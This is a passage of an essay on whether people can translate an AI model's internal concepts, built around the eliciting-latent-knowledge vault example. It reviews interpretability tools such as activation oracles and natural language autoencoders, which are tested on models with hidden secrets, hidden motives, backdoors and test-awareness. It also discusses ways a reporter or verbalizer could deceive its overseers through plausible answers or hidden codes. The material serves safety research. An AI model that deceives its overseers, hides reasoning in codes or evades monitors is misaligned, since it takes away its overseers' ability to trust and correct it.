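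The problem is worse in the approximate version. Suppose that when the footage shows a diamond, there is one chance in a thousand that it is a fake. The footage then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence comes close to meeting the redundancy condition. But the predictor's variable V, which is on when the video shows a diamond, leaves equally little uncertainty. By this measure V is an excellent translation of "the diamond is there," although it is wrong in every case that the owner is worried about. The measure is an average over all cases, so errors that occur only in rare cases barely affect it.

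The owner could instead let X₁ be the result of scratching the stone and X₂ the result of weighing it. Whether the stone is a diamond comes much closer to being a natural latent over these two tests, even for someone holding a good fake. If the predictor agreed with the owner about how likely each combination of results is, and had variables that mediated between the results, those variables would have to determine whether the stone is a diamond. But nobody has trained the predictor to forecast scratch tests, so the owner has no assurance that it meets either condition.

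The owner uses the predictor because it forecasts better than any person can, so the two do not in general assign the same probabilities, even to the footage. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes many language models and image classifiers. These models turn each input into a vector (a list of numbers) and compare it with a vector for each possible output. If two such models make identical predictions, and their vectors point in enough different directions, a linear map (one that only scales and adds the numbers) turns one model's vectors into the other's. The paper found that nearly identical predictions may not be enough to guarantee this.

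Nielsen and colleagues then constructed pairs of models that make nearly the same predictions even though their input vectors are far from linearly related. They shuffled the positions of the outputs' vectors and moved the input vectors to match. As they lengthened the output vectors, both models became nearly certain of the same answers and the gap between their predictions shrank toward zero, but the input vectors stayed as far from a linear relationship as before. They also found very dissimilar vectors in some image classifiers that performed about equally well. There is still a map between the constructed models, but it is nonlinear, so anyone who looked only for linear maps would miss it.

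Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't limit how complicated the map from Bob's latent to Alice's can be. Bob could use an encrypted copy of X₁ as his latent. It mediates just as well as X₁ does, so Alice's natural latent is a function of it, but she would have to break the encryption to use that function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even people who share natural latents must do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer" to which ones. The theorem therefore better supports the view that a translation exists and the problem is to find it than the view that Davidson dissolved the problem.

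### Translating whales without a dictionary

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) address part of the problem of finding a translation. They want to translate sperm whale calls without examples that pair calls with their English meanings. To define success, they imagine a mermaid fluent in both languages. When whales discuss something for which English has no words, the mermaid may have to write "(something about echolocation)."

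The method starts with a set of possible translators and a measure, ρ, of how plausible an English text is as something a whale might say. A language model can supply this measure. GPT-3, for instance, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than a thousand times as likely as the same sentence with "father." Given recorded calls x₁ to xₘ, the method picks the translator f that makes this product as large as possible:

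ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

Goldwasser and colleagues use plausibility in much the way Davidson uses charity, though they don't draw the comparison. Davidson's interpreter looks for a translation on which speakers are mostly right, while Goldwasser and colleagues look for one on which speakers mostly say plausible things.

A wrong translator may produce one plausible sentence but is less likely to produce a plausible longer text. In their example, a whale says it has just come back from the reef, where there were many sea turtles. A translator that always writes "ocean basin" for "reef" produces a text about a thousand times less probable than the correct translation, presumably because turtles don't live at the bottom of the deep ocean. If it also translates "sea turtles" as something else, other sentences will stop making sense.

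In one of their two models of language, some texts are nonsense for both whales and people, and these shared impossibilities help to expose wrong translators. With at least 99% probability, the share of calls that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times:

log|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

|Θ| is the number of possible translators, so log|Θ| is roughly the length of the description needed to specify one. α is the share of texts that are nonsense in both languages, m is the number of recorded calls, and |T| is the number of different things that whales say. Errors therefore become rarer with simpler translators, more common ground, more recordings and a richer whale language. For some sets of translators, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Perhaps surprisingly, the number of recordings needed is not much greater than if someone had supplied the correct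 translations.

In the other model, each text reports a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which. Suppose one Welsh sentence contains "siarc" twice, and the only English sentence with a repeated noun is "sharks eat sharks." Then "siarc" probably means "shark," and the other words can be worked out in a similar way. But if two sets of animals have the same pattern of who eats whom, more sentences may never be enough to tell them apart. A translator that swaps "left" and "right" might likewise go undetected. One part of this model's error bound doesn't shrink with more data, though it does shrink as the network of relations becomes denser.

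None of this supports Davidson's claim that a translation must exist, because Goldwasser and colleagues assume that one does. Their theory requires the correct translator to be among the candidates, and in their main models English can express everything the whales say. They also measure only how much data the method needs, and leave open whether any computer could find the best translator in a reasonable time. Their theory treats the problem as one of finding the translation, and people who see the problem that way can take some encouragement from it.

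However, these bounds don't carry over easily to a reporter, because they depend on wrong translators happening to produce nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues note, for a simpler model, that someone who knew which texts were plausible before choosing a translator could pick a badly wrong one whose output was no less plausible. Training a reporter on the owner's judgments can have the same effect, since a human simulator's answers always sound plausible to the owner.

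Their main models also require translators to give different source texts different translations. This rules out the human simulator, which gives the same answer for REAL′ and FAKE′, but also the honest map c, because c ignores the bacteria. For translators that lose information, they suggest balancing plausibility against how much of the original someone could recover from the translation. If plausibility gets too much weight, the method may translate everything as "Hello." If recovery gets more weight, a human simulator could still do well by varying its answers with the predictor's state, as in one of the ELK prize counterexamples.

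*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) raises a puzzle about two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. It offers theoretical arguments and early experiments suggesting that, for a sufficiently complex language, people may be able to detect such faults from the translator's English output alone, without interacting with the animals or observing them. This approach is more promising for whales than for the vault, because the vault's reporter is trained on what humans already believe about the vault, while no whale translator has been trained on its listeners' beliefs about the conversation.

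## What experiments show about concepts that models have and people lack

Researchers have searched trained networks for concepts that people lack, and have tried to teach people some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a distinction that helps interpret the results. Some of the concepts a model uses are beyond people's understanding only because nobody has explained them well yet. Alien concepts, by contrast, play a part in the model's computation and are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms.

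The word "effectively" makes this a claim about practice. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a language with no translation at all, but this definition counts a concept as alien if its shortest translation would fill a library. Such concepts are therefore coherent even if Davidson was right, and we need experiments to find out how common they are.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that general-purpose neural networks have "few, or no" alien concepts that are vital to their behavior. In the strong version, people could understand everything important about how a suitable class of intelligences behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as memory devices. In the weak version, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave others to define that class and give no arguments for either version. They hold that the project of understanding networks from the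 inside would fail unless something like the weak version were true, but this is not evidence that it is true. The weak version would also not be enough for the SmartVault's owners if the part nobody understood included where the diamond is.

### Convergence between models

If networks with different designs and training data arrive at similar concepts, those concepts may reflect the world more than the quirks of one network, and people might share them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that networks do converge in this way as they become more capable. They gave pictures to image models and the captions to language models, then checked whether pictures that were close together in an image model's representation had captions that were close together in a language model's. More capable language models matched the image models better. But the match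 reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and two such models usually give the same text quite different vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a translator from one model's vectors to another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both. The translator learned to produce vectors that, as a group, resembled the second model's, and that returned roughly to the originals when translated back. In the best cases, its output had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct vectors, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. It also matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without an error.

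Goldwasser and colleagues had to assume that a correct translator was among their candidates, whereas here training found a good one. This favors the view that translations between ontologies exist and that the problem is to find them. However, the embedding models all learned from text that people wrote, and the image models from pictures that people chose to take, so these shared human sources might account for much of the resemblance. Also, with a map between two models' vectors, we could translate one set into the other without knowing what either means.

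In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi discusses recent work by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron-level units have one main function, often with minor related ones. thezvi considers the work important but overhyped, and warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%.

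If the estimate holds up, it is evidence against the messy mismatch that Christiano and colleagues feared most, at least in language models. But an auditor can recognize that a neuron has one main job only if they have some description of that job, and a concept spread over thousands of neurons may not show up in a count of single neurons. Qwen also learned from human writing, so we need a network that never saw any to find out what a network does without that influence.

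### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Earlier researchers had nevertheless found human-like chess concepts in its network. This is better evidence of convergence than a resemblance between two language models, though AlphaZero and human players share the same board, rules and aim of winning.

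Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task, contains nothing irrelevant, and can be passed on to another agent. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which they represent as a vector v. To find it, they solve this problem:

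minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Schut and colleagues were mainly interested in concepts that motivate a plan, so they used both AlphaZero's network and its search through possible continuations. Their method didn't require anyone to name a concept beforehand, whereas the probes that Chalmers discusses can find only propositions that someone has already thought of.

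Most vectors found this way would be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they checked whether another AI agent with no prior knowledge of it could learn it and do better at a task as a result. To test whether it was novel, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and kept the concept only if it contained information that was missing from the human games. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so concepts did not pass this test just because AlphaZero's games were more varied.

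They then turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the kingside by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1, planning to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. The grandmasters first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, then tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

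Kuhn said that a historian can learn an old scientific vocabulary without translating it. The grandmasters seem to have done something similar, since they learned from examples rather than English definitions. So the study gives some support to the view that we could acquire a machine's concepts even where we have no words for them. It also supports the view that the difficulty lies in finding a way to access those concepts, since AlphaZero had been playing such moves for years before anyone extracted the concepts behind them in this form.

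We can learn much less about alien concepts from this result, because the teachability filter was there to remove concepts that no student could learn, and the grandmasters would never have seen them. The method would also miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction. The study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement might have come from practice.

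It is also unclear whether the grandmasters gained new concepts. Schut and colleagues report that the discovered concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional human principles. They suspect that people, unlike AlphaZero, learn strong habits about which ideas matter in which positions. We could say that AlphaZero has a concept of regrouping that players lacked, or that it shares their concept but has different beliefs about when regrouping is worthwhile. Davidson held that nothing settles such a choice, and the puzzle scores don't, since they would improve in either case.

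For the vault's owners, the more important difference is that players can check their judgments of chess positions. A player who doubts that the queen move is best can play on or test the move with a strong chess program. An owner who had learned one of the predictor's concepts from examples would still need to know whether it was active in the cases that matter, and no one can supply labeled examples for those cases.

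### Coining words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues expected that communicating machine concepts might require new language, but they avoided the need for it by relying on the grandmasters' skill at generalizing from examples. In the 2025 paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued for creating that language. Kim had also worked on the AlphaZero study. They propose neologisms, new words that each stand for either a human concept we want to convey to a model or a machine concept we want to learn.

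In their demonstrations, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word. One such word let them control the length of the model's answers. Another made its answers to a repeated question more varied. Since the rest of the model didn't change, the words must have drawn on abilities it already had.

This is a working version of the integration that Cappelen and Dever discuss, in which we take a machine's content into our own language. The two words show that a short label can pick out the model's own version of a concept more reliably than a description in ordinary English. They don't show that people can acquire a concept they lacked, because we could already talk about length and variety. A word for an unfamiliar concept would face the problem of "gloobish", since people could use it to get results from the model long before they knew what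 it meant.

### Asking a second model what an activation means

Much of the recent work instead translates a model's internal states into existing English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt alongside a plain question, such as whether a piece of text is positive, and the oracle answers in words. This is quite close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined, although it reads a language model rather than a video predictor.

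The training data contained about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions given to the examined model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions with known answers, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after those that had produced the activations. This task requires no labels and works with any text.

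Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to help a user guess a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle read activations from a conversation in which the word did not appear, and named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, a model secretly followed encoded instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier internal method. On one of the three kinds of secret, though, the oracle did worse than a method that didn't look inside the model and instead had it complete a sentence that began with words like "The secret is".

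An oracle might score well by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then answering as anyone who had read that text would. This would be more worrying than a good score that came from skill at reading activations. Researchers call it text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names it as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. A human simulator does something very similar with video instead of text.

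To rule it out, researchers need questions whose answers aren't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people with six facts each, such as a favorite food and a country of origin, and trained models on biographies of them. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person. With the full training data, the oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles get some information from the activations that isn't in the text, but they miss most of it. When asked directly, the open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly. But they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not have stored the facts very robustly.

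These oracles often guess wrong, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, they answer even when they have little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own oracles by about 10% in either direction. An oracle may also base a plausible answer on the question alone if the question is suggestive, such as whether a model believes that a user is Russian.

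If an oracle doesn't report a concept, the concept may still be present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present in an activation and information that an oracle can turn into the intended answer, and describes oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training. People can name these concepts, so the oracles failed to find a translation that exists. People can also name the secrets used in the other tests. Researchers could mark the answers because they had chosen each secret, and a test built that way can't contain anything its designers have no words for.

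### A round trip through English

Nobody can mark the answers when the question is what an ordinary activation represents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes this and describes a way around it, which is to translate each activation into English and back. One copy of the examined model, the verbalizer, reads an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for coming close to the original. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

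1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A pair that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Before this training, the researchers trained both copies on summaries written by another model, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. By the end of training, the score was between 0.6 and 0.8.

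The explanations can reveal things that the examined model didn't write. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding. The model never wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations contained signs of this suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

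Anthropic also ran an auditing game with a model trained to have a hidden motive. The model put chocolate in recipes and showed dozens of other odd habits because it believed that the systems that score AI responses favored them. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time when it could use the explanations, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the motive. Some of what the auditor read may have come from those weights rather than from the activations.

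#### How researchers check the translations

Some claims in the explanations are about the text the model was reading, so researchers can check them against it. A substantial share are false, and further training doesn't reduce that share. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and that claims which recur at several nearby words are more reliable than those which appear once. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to judge whether a single claim is true.

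No one has confirmed that the same principles carry over to claims about a model's beliefs, though it is natural to apply them there. We would also expect a verbalizer to give explanations that fit the theme and keep recurring if it had worked out the context and then made a reasonable guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle make inferences beyond what the activation contains, and that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of their main tests.

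Interventions provide better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it," the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words such as "carrots," then ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the other results were odd.

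In another experiment, the model's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, but a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and adding the resulting difference to the activations made the model give odd numbers much more often. This result is harder to explain away than the rabbit result, because the edit didn't insert the answer that the model gave.

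Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires this sort of evidence that the model relies on the representation. The experiment is interesting for Davidson's argument because the researchers did not assume the model was right about anything. They changed a sentence, predicted what the model would do if the sentence had the meaning they gave it, and were right more often than expected by chance.

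#### The round trip in the vault

Existing tools read language models, but suppose someone trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on the SmartVault's predictor. If the verbalizer wrote "the diamond is in the vault" for both REAL′ and FAKE′, the reconstructor couldn't tell the two states apart. A description that mentioned the hacked camera would allow a better reconstruction. The round trip therefore rewards a description for capturing what is in the predictor, whatever the owners believe, which is an important advantage over training a reporter on the owners' labels.

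It doesn't fully remove the incentive for dishonesty. The verbalizer could write "the diamond is safe" in one case and "the diamond is secure" in the other, and the reconstructor could learn what the difference means. Several proposals for the ELK prize failed because of a similar trick. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the wording had carried hidden information, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction, but each lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

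This is reassuring about the typical case. But the score is an average over many activations, and thefts hidden by a hack are rare, so ignoring them, or using a code only for them, would lower a verbalizer's score very little. Similarly, V is very close to a perfect translation of "the diamond is there" when we measure the error in bits.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses tools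 that do this to monitor its models. That fits the view that translations exist and researchers have to find them. It is little evidence about concepts that have no translation, because these tools produce English whatever activations they are given.

### Whether English output could reveal an alien concept

If an activation oracle were applied to an activation that encoded an alien concept, it would still produce an English sentence. The sentence might describe the nearest human concept or be a bad guess, and we would have trouble telling either from an ordinary mistake. Tools that output single words have the same limit. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers as tokens. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, partly because it filters out spurious tokens. Filtering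 is sensible, but the readout for a concept with no matching word might well look spurious too.

Activations reconstructed from the text explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the originals, so between a fifth and two-fifths is missing from the text or lost in reconstruction. This gap is related to the one we would find by building a second predictor from descriptions of the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained as one way to make "most" precise in the weak version of their conjecture, and by that standard English already covers most of what these activations contain.

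But the remainder could have mundane causes. The explanations are under 500 tokens long, so they can't fit a lot of ordinary detail. Some of the variance may be noise, and the reconstructor may produce the wrong activation from a good description. We also can't tell from the size of the remainder how much it matters, since a small difference in an activation can change what a model does.

An accident in the early experiments may be more revealing. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the initial training on summaries, the verbalizer's text in some runs turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Training had produced a code that the two copies could use but people couldn't read. The reconstructor got information about the activation from the text, which showed that the text wasn't noise, contrary to Rorty's claim that we could never tell an untranslatable language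 from noise.

This doesn't make the code a language in Davidson's sense, or its contents alien. The garbled text may have described the same themes and rhymes as the readable explanations, only more compactly. But the experiment does show that training for accuracy did not naturally produce English. To get output they could read, the researchers had to start with readable summaries and add a penalty to keep the text from drifting too far. The fluent English of the final explanations is therefore no evidence that the model's own concepts resemble ours.

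Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable." Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though researchers can detect it by other means. But people designed the trigger and can describe it easily, so what a model can't express may differ greatly from what people can't understand. A verbalizer built from the model could fail in both cases.

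Researchers looking for an alien concept would therefore have to start with a method that doesn't need words. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are mostly off, come closer because nobody has to name the features in advance. But they still involve human theory, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, since anyone who uses one assumes that concepts are rarely active and correspond to directions. A researcher who can't say what a feature stands for also still doesn't know whether it is alien, badly isolated or merely unfamiliar.

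The AlphaZero study suggests a better test, though it is a reconstruction that Schut and colleagues didn't run. They kept the concepts that another AI agent could learn. Researchers could show these concepts to people and look for ones that the AI student learns but people never do. The student's success would show that the concept was real, useful and properly extracted. If strong players repeatedly failed to learn it, despite good examples and plenty of time, that would be evidence that it was alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. It would not be proof, because the players might still learn it from a better teacher or better puzzles.
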